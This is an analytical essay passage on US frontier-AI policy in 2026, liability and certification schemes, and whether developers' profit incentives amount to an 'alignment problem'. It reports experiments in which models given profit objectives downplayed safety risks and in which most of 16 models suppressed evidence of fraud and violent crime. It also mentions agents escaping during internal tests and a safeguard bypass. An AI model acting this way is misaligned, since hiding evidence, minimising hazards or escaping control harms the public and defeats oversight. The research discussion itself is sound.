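The federal government took a different approach in June 2026, when an executive order from President Trump told agencies to create a voluntary system for examining powerful models (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* explains that three agencies had 60 days to develop classified tests of models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. They would also decide how capable a model had to be to count as a "covered frontier model". The order states that it does not authorise any licensing requirement, as Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* notes.

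Within two weeks, the government had acted against a model already on the market. The Brennan Center (2026) calls the action a chaotic ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's newest public model. The Commerce Department used export controls, and Anthropic had to withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July. Later in June, OpenAI at first gave its GPT-5.6 models only to organisations the government had vetted, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) concluded that the supposedly voluntary programme was an involuntary licensing system.

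Its legal basis was weak. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog questions whether export rules can cover a model's answers before the model has produced them. The government might have tried to control the model itself as an export, but in 2025 it had cancelled the rule that would have created the export category needed to do so. In *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*, J. Benton Heath (2026) criticises the executive order for relying on broad presidential discretion and trying to avoid ordinary rulemaking and accountability.

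The framework fits the outside-party view best of the five. The government has something like the neighbours' right to forbid the factory's fumes, and it uses this right against releases it considers dangerous. It doesn't order developers to work for the public's benefit, as a principal would. It also doesn't regulate prices or make anyone provide a service, and in June it took a service away.

But the neighbours in this case are mainly Americans. A ban on foreign use of a model treats foreigners as a source of danger. The hospital in Kenya loses access to a tool that could help it find flaws in its software, and it has no say in whether the model is safe enough for Americans to use.

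The public can't see how the government uses its power either, which creates another agency problem, with the government as the agent. The administration reportedly finished the framework in August but declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, points out that outsiders don't know which models it covers or who has access to it. Secret cyber tests may be justified, because a published test could show attackers what to try. Keeping the procedure secret is much harder to justify, since voters then can't tell whether officials protect them or favour certain companies.

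The power to block releases can easily get the developer in the example to run the tests. If the release would earn it 40, it will spend 25 to get permission. But the power works only if permission depends on what the developer does. Suppose a forced withdrawal costs the developer 100. If the chance of one is 20% whether or not it tests, the threat gives it no reason to test. If testing cuts the chance to 5%, its expected loss falls by 15.

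The June action looks more like the first of these. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the decision arbitrary. It apparently followed an Amazon report that someone had found a way around the model's safeguards, and the government didn't base it on formal tests or agreed limits. Customers suffered because the model was already in use. The government may have been right to worry about Fable 5, but other developers couldn't tell from its decision what they had to do to avoid the same treatment. A published licensing law would set out the requirements. If courts regard a model's answers as protected speech, the law would also need to provide for prompt decisions and a right of appeal.

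### Certification in exchange for legal protection

A voluntary scheme has to offer developers something, and Law360's *Trump's AI Cyber Directive Leaves Cos. Guessing At Upside* reports doubts about whether the 2026 order does. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes a clear reward. The government would authorise private bodies to certify developers that meet a high standard of care. Developers that chose to take part would receive protection from tort claims over harm users caused by misusing their models.

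In the example, this incentive is strong. Suppose the certifying body requires the extra tests, and an uncertified developer would pay for all the harm. Certification then saves the developer an expected 30, so it will take part even if the tests cost 25. Strict liability alone wouldn't get it to test at that cost, because it would still owe 10 on average after testing, a saving of only 20.

But the reward is worth only as much as the liability it removes. If the developer expects the hospitals to recover a tenth of their losses, protection is worth 3 to it, and it won't spend 10 to get it. Ball's proposal therefore works only if courts hold developers responsible for much of what their users do. Legislators who wanted developers to take part might have to increase liability first.

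Part of the reward would come from compensation the hospitals could no longer recover. If they could have recovered all their losses in court, certification leaves them worse off, because they bear 10 of expected harm without compensation. If they could have recovered only a tenth, they gain, because the expected loss they bear falls from 27 to 10. A public compensation fund, financed by certified developers, could protect them in both cases, but it would reduce the developers' reward.

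Ball wants several certifying bodies to compete, partly because nobody yet knows which methods work best. Competition could also favour the most lenient body, since a developer that found one willing to skip the tests would get the same protection and save 10. Ball includes safeguards against this. How well they work would depend largely on whether the government noticed a lenient body before an attack revealed the problem and was willing to withdraw its authorisation.

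The proposal could also help rival developers share information. Ball points out that they risk breaking antitrust law if they do this directly, for example with safety research. A certifying body could act as an intermediary, so that when one company discovered a dangerous flaw, the others could look for it in their own models.

### Regulating companies instead of models

Models can be dangerous before release, although the example places the danger at release. OpenAI's agents escaped in July during internal cybersecurity tests, which a rule that applied only to releases would not have covered. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, proposes rules that apply to a developer as a whole, including the models it uses internally and its protection against sabotage by its own staff. The rules would apply to any company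 that spent more than a set amount each year on AI research or computing power.

Their main reason is that models are hard to define in law. A 2024 California bill, which the governor vetoed, would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train. In the month of the veto, OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that beat many larger ones at mathematics and programming. The bill almost certainly would not have covered it, because much of its ability came from the computing power it used while answering. Ball and Ramakrishnan also ask how a law should count failed training runs, or a model whose design another AI system discovered. A company's annual spending is easier to measure, and a company would find it harder to stay just below a spending limit without ceasing to compete.

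The 2026 framework partly avoids this difficulty by testing what models can do. But it needs a separate test for each kind of danger, and the order called only for tests of cyberattack capabilities. If the model in the example were good at designing viruses instead, it might be released without being tested.

Agency theory supports rules for whole companies because a principal wants to know how its agent works and can learn little about that from one finished product. But Ball and Ramakrishnan don't claim that developers work for the public. They think the main task of regulation, at least for now, is to help the public and the government understand the risks. That aim is compatible with all five views.

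The spending limit exempts small companies. Such a company is also likely to be worth much less than 500, so liability won't make it run the tests either. Ball and Ramakrishnan can reply that the newest dangers should appear first at the companies that spend the most. That is probably true, but the best open-weight models are only some months behind those companies' models. The hospitals will need to repair their software in those months, before a small company can build the model in the example cheaply.

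## Whether developers' incentives are an alignment problem

Fines, liability and insurance would all change what the developer in the invented case gains or loses, and so get it to run its tests. Some writers use the term "alignment problem" for the fault that these remedies correct. They take the term from AI research, where it means the problem of getting an AI system to do what people intend or value.

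LaCroix gives the example of software used to decide where police patrol. Its designers want to reduce crime, but they can't measure future crime, so they train the software on past arrests, which partly reflect where the police used to patrol. The software sends officers back to the same neighbourhoods, where they make more arrests, and these seem to confirm the prediction. This can happen without anyone intending it, because the software's goal is only a proxy for the designers' goal.

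In this ordinary sense, a model can be aligned with a bad person. If a swindler asks for a convincing fake invoice and the model produces one, it has done what its user intended. One can call the model misaligned only by counting the interests of people other than the user.

### Three wider accounts of alignment

Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024), in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, treat alignment as a four-way relation among the AI system, its user, its developer and society. Most of them worked for Google, so their account also applies to their own employer. They consider an assistant misaligned if it disproportionately favours itself over the user or society, the user over society, the developer over the user or society, or society over the user. They also consider it misaligned if it harms the user or society without benefiting anyone.

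A developer's incentives matter directly to alignment. A chatbot that keeps people talking longer than is good for them favours the developer over the user. If a developer saves money by skipping tests that would have protected the hospitals, its model favours the developer over society. Gabriel and colleagues think commercial pressure makes such failures likely. A company has reason to build what users like rather than what benefits them, to make switching to a rival difficult, and to neglect non-users, especially when the harm is spread thinly among them.

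The four parties don't have equal claims. Strong privacy protection may please users but deprive the developer of valuable data. Gabriel and colleagues wouldn't call such a product misaligned for that reason, though it might be a bad business.

The word "disproportionately" is important because every successful product benefits its maker. Gabriel and colleagues want people to decide what is proportionate through a fair process, such as public deliberation. LaCroix thinks this would help but wouldn't be enough, because people could agree on a procedure and still be unable to check whether a model follows the result.

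LaCroix sorts the causes of misalignment along three axes:

- Objectives: the goal that designers give a system may be a poor stand-in for what they want, as with the arrest records.
- Information: people may be unable to see or verify what the system is doing.
- Principals: the system may serve some people at the expense of others.

A model can do well on one axis and badly on another, as when its goal is exactly right for the company that sells it but wrong for the people it affects. Progress on one axis can also make progress on another harder, since consulting more groups makes it harder to write down a single objective. LaCroix expects these problems to get worse as models become more general and reach more kinds of people. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, was comparatively easy to align because it had one well-defined task and few people had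 conflicting interests in it.

LaCroix concludes that alignment is a matter of governance that institutions have to manage continuously. Liability rules and safety boards can influence which objectives developers choose. Audits and incident reports give outsiders information, and public consultation or democratic oversight can change whose interests count. The developer's incentives affect all three axes because the company chooses the objective, decides how much to disclose and has to please customers and investors.

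O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, go further and blame the economic system. They argue that an economy devoted to endless growth is not aligned with human wellbeing or a healthy environment, so the AI that companies build in it is unlikely to be aligned with them either. They want to turn the main AI laboratories into nonprofits with collective ownership. They also see a strong case for nationalising AI development, or for an international body like CERN, the physics laboratory that a group of mostly European states runs. They would limit the energy that data centres may use, and have AI systems meet several minimum standards instead of maximising one quantity.

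They write that developing artificial general intelligence in such an economy would mean training it to pursue exponential growth. This step in their argument is weak, because a company that wants profit usually trains its model to write software and answer questions that customers will pay for, rather than to pursue profit. The profit motive affects the model indirectly, through decisions such as how long to test it and whether to reward answers that flatter the user.

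Changing the owner also wouldn't remove every bad incentive. OpenAI started as a nonprofit but still needed investors' money. A nationalised developer could face the same pressure to hurry if another country were close behind. An international body would deal with that problem better, provided the leading countries joined it.

### Claims about models and claims about companies

People who call developers' incentives an alignment problem may mean either that these incentives can make a developer's AI misaligned with society or that the developer is itself a misaligned agent. The two claims need different support.

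*Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) supplies useful terms for the claim about models. A system is directly aligned if it pursues its operator's goals, and socially aligned if its goals fit those of society, counting everyone it affects. In one of the paper's examples, Ted builds a program to screen job applicants and leaves race out of the data to avoid bias. The program infers race from names and addresses, so it is not directly aligned. In another, Mark builds a system that recommends posts on a social network to keep people engaged. He learns that it is greatly increasing political polarisation and changes nothing. His system is directly aligned but not socially aligned, because it does what he wants and harms other people.

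This is true even if none of those people is Mark's principal. The harm is an externality, like the factory's fumes, so no objection to the agency view undermines the claim about models. This also means that better engineering is not always good for the public. A method that made AI systems follow their operators' intentions more exactly would solve Ted's problem, but it would also help Mark keep people engaged.

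The claim about companies requires a standard that the developer ought to meet, and each of the five views sets a different one. The earlier choice between an advertising tool (worth $3 billion to the company) and a disease-detection tool (worth $1 billion to the company and $10 billion to patients) shows how much they differ.

| View | What the developer ought to do | Is it misaligned if it builds the advertising tool? |
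|---|---|---|
| Agency | Advance the public's interests | Yes |
| Outside party | Avoid wronging anyone | No |
| Stakeholder theory | Give everyone it affects fair weight | Yes, unless a fair weight for the patients' gain is below a fifth of the weight for profit |
| Social license | Keep the acceptance of the people it affects | Only if they find out and object |
| Public utility | Serve customers on fair terms | No, unless the law requires it to offer the disease tool |

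Friedman would add that the developer is well aligned, because it is doing what its shareholders want within the rules. Someone who calls it misaligned is therefore using a different standard and has to defend that standard.

### An experiment with profit mandates

*The Profit Alignment Problem* (Eric So, 2026) tests how language models behave when people tell them to pursue profit. Eight models acted as financial assistants at a fictional maker of cleaning products. In each trial, a model read one document containing an ambiguous warning. One document reported that workplace accidents had risen from one to two to four over three quarters, but the safety coordinator noted that four was below the company's threshold of five for telling the board. The others described a cluster of near-accidents on one shift and a chemical whose eye-irritation score lay on the border between two hazard classes.

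The control version of the prompt gave the models no overall objective. A second version set maximising profitability as their primary objective, with instructions to neither report routine variation nor miss serious risks. A third added the costs of both kinds of error. Each of the eight models was tested 50 times on every combination of three documents and three prompt versions, for a total of 3,600 trials. A panel of three language models, one of them also among the eight tested, judged whether each answer accepted the reassuring explanation.

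The plain profit objective raised the share of answers that accepted the risk by 6.8 percentage points, and the version that listed costs raised it by 5.4. The share that recommended telling the board fell from 74.4% to 60.5% with the plain objective and to 66.0% with the version that listed costs. The models also rated the same risks as less severe. They hadn't overlooked the risk, since they mentioned it in their written reasoning in more than 99% of cases, but the share of cases in which they used a financial argument to dismiss it rose from 24.2% to 36.1%.

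The effect varied widely between models. It was 20.7 points for OpenAI's o4-mini, more than 15 for xAI's Grok 3 Mini and about 12 for DeepSeek R1, and these three models account for most of the average. It was close to zero for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Alibaba's Qwen3. Baidu's ERNIE 4.5 and ByteDance's Seed 1.6 responded mainly to the version that listed costs. All eight were well behind the best models by the time the results appeared. In a small follow-up, the effect on o4-mini fell from about 20 points to 3 when it reasoned for longer, so the results may be a poor guide to newer models.

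Objectives other than profit also had this effect. Another follow-up used four models and removed the instruction about routine variation. A bare profit objective raised acceptance by 8.3 points, while growth and efficiency each raised it by 9.7. Objectives labelled "stakeholder aligned" and "profit plus safety" each raised it by 6.4, though these two results narrowly missed the usual test of statistical significance. An objective that mentioned only safety made almost no difference. Adding stakeholders or safety to a company's profit objective might therefore not solve the problem.

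An obvious objection is that the models were only following instructions, to which So replies that an equally forceful safety objective should then have changed their answers too. This isn't conclusive, because every version of the main prompt already told the models to inform the board about safety trends that suggested systemic risk, so a safety objective may have added little. The documents were also designed to be ambiguous enough that a competent reviewer could have decided either way. The experiment therefore shows that the objective changed the models' judgement, but not that it made their answers wrong. When a danger was clear, every model reported it, whatever its objective.

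The experiment tested instructions to a model, not how developers behave. Nobody at OpenAI or xAI made a decision in it, and the profit at stake belonged to an invented customer. In Gabriel and colleagues' terms, a model that played down the accidents was favouring its user over society, and its developer gained nothing in particular. To learn how developers' incentives affect their models, researchers would need to know how revenue influences what the companies train for and how long they test.

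*I must delete the evidence* (Rivasseau, 2026) has the same limit, because it also tested what models do with a goal they are given. Rivasseau put 16 leading models into a scenario in which they had to maximise a company's profit. In a majority of cases, they chose to suppress evidence of fraud and violent crime to protect the company. This behaviour was much worse, and the right answer was clear this time.

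### How far companies resemble misaligned AI

People who claim that the developer itself is misaligned often compare companies to AI systems. Kuipers (2012) argued that corporations are artificial intelligent agents that people already live with, though he thought the danger of robots taking over the world was very small. O'Reilly (2023), in *The Alignment Problem Is Not New*, borrows the science fiction writer Charlie Stross's description of companies as "slow AIs" and says that people have ordered them to maximise profit. Directors and executives are supposed to restrain the company, but they often receive stock options, so they gain from the pursuit of profit they are supposed to keep in check.

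*Analogies between scaling labs and misaligned superintelligent AI* compares OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta to a misaligned superintelligent AI. It lists poor incentives, the pursuit of power, secrecy, deception and resistance to correction as similarities, but also notes many differences.

| | Where the comparison holds | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Goals | Profit, like a training score, is an imperfect stand-in for what people want | A company's staff have other aims as well, and a new law can change what is profitable |
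| Power | Developers seek money, computing power and political influence | Rivals, courts and legislatures can limit what a company gains |
| Secrecy | Outsiders see little of what happens inside | Staff can testify or talk to reporters, and courts can demand documents |
| Correction | OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive and could not make the decision last | Two attorneys general later won concessions from OpenAI |
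| Ability | A company can do things that no individual could | Its plans come from people, so other people can usually understand them |
| Speed | Many employees can work on a problem at once | Large companies often react slowly, which gives governments time to respond |

In a comment on the list, a Google DeepMind employee objected that many of its arguments would apply equally well to individual AI safety researchers, who also have imperfect incentives and don't publish everything. The list's author agreed but replied that the companies have far more money, talent and power, which makes a small misalignment more dangerous. That is a fair reply, but it makes the companies' power the reason for concern, and their likeness to AI systems adds little to it.

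The row on ability may matter most. Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences* points out that companies are not "efficient", meaning that outsiders can often see that a company's beliefs are wrong or its plans are poor. A company's share price sometimes collapses right after it does something stupid, because investors notice a mistake its managers missed. People who fear a superintelligent AI expect it to make no mistakes that humans could spot and exploit, so society's experience with corporations doesn't show that such an AI would be manageable.

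Remedies for developers' incentives can't simply be applied to AI systems. Fines and dismissals influence companies because the people who run them care about money and their jobs. *Governing AI Agents* expresses doubt that incentives, monitoring and enforcement will work as well on AI systems that make decisions very quickly, on a huge scale, and in ways people can't interpret. A regulator has fairly good tools for dealing with a developer that skips its tests, but much poorer ones for dealing with a model that has escaped its developer's control.

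Several differences in the table depend on companies being made up of people. An engineer can refuse to hide a test result, or resign and tell a legislator about it. Giving that engineer's work to the developer's own models removes some of this protection and makes the company more like the AI systems in the comparison. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) predicts that companies will face growing pressure to adopt AI as it proves useful. Staff could lose their influence without any executive planning it, because each replacement may save money and look sensible by itself.

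### Objections to the wider usage

Critics of the wider usage can say that it confuses a technical problem with an ordinary conflict of interest. If every AI company gave up profit, their engineers still wouldn't know how to make sure that a very capable model does what they intend. Someone who believes that the alignment problem is really about capitalism may wrongly conclude that new owners would solve it. O'Neill and colleagues avoid the worst version of this mistake because they accept that there is also a technical problem.

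The best reply is that the incentive problem and the engineering problem affect each other. A company in a hurry may release a model before its engineers understand why it misbehaves, and a company protecting trade secrets may stop outsiders from finding the fault. LaCroix argues that AI systems are hard to see inside partly because of how companies organise their work and what they keep secret. This is a good reason to study the two problems together, but they still need separate names, and Korinek and Balwit's "direct" and "social" alignment work well enough.

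The phrase "aligned with society" can also hide the choice of whose interests count, because it sounds as if society had a single set of wishes. Suppose a third of voters want a company to release a new model now, with testing it first as their second choice and a ban as their last. Another third prefer testing, then a ban, then release now. The last third prefer a ban, then release now, then testing, which they believe only creates false confidence. Two thirds of voters then prefer release now to testing, two thirds prefer testing to a ban, and two thirds prefer a ban to release now, so whatever the government decides, a majority would rather have something else. Arrow proved in 1950 that no method of combining people's rankings can reliably avoid this problem while meeting a few reasonable conditions, unless one person dictates the result.

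Korinek and Balwit accept this objection and aim for less. They call a system socially misaligned only when it goes against something people broadly agree on, such as that it is better to save lives or that AI should not cause human extinction. This answers the objection but leaves out many of the disputes that matter in practice. For example, nearly everyone wants hospitals to be safe from attack, but people agree much less on whether that is worth a three-month delay for everybody who would use the new model.

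The agreement also depends on which group one asks. Korinek and Balwit observe that a company's AI can serve everyone connected with it and still hurt the company's competitors, or serve a whole country and threaten another. A model that Americans consider well aligned may look quite different to the hospital in Kenya.

A more dismissive objection is that the alignment framing adds nothing to the concepts of externality and regulation. Korinek and Balwit themselves define social alignment largely in terms of externalities. Weitzel notes in *AI Governance as Corporate Governance* that corporate theorists have worked on the same problem for a century under other names. They use "agency costs" for an agent's failures toward the party it works for, and "corporate purpose" for the question of what a company owes to society.

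Weitzel sees the overlap as a reason to borrow ideas from corporate governance. He applied one of them, a structure with several tiers of authority, to AI systems and found that it gave better control and performance than a single AI agent. Tallarita (2023), in *AI Is Testing the Limits of Corporate Governance*, asks whether ideas from AI safety could also help with old problems of running companies. The shared vocabulary causes some confusion, but it will have been worthwhile if such exchanges keep producing results.

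The wider usage also covers more than externalities in the usual sense. Korinek and Balwit include the wages workers lose when AI takes over their jobs, so the translator's loss would count. Gabriel and colleagues include harm a chatbot does to its own user, who has accepted the developer's terms and so is a party to the transaction.

Korinek and Balwit also separate two causes of social misalignment, which the word "externality" doesn't distinguish. Sometimes an operator breaks an existing norm, as when a lender uses AI to discriminate illegally, and the remedy is to enforce the law. In other cases, a new ability causes harm that no existing norm covers, so somebody has to write a new rule.

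These replies justify using the term "alignment" for the effects of a developer's incentives on its model. They give much weaker support to the claim that the company itself is misaligned. If a developer saves $10 billion by skipping tests, "conflict of interest" describes the problem at least as well as "misalignment", and it has the advantage that listeners will ask whose interests are in conflict.
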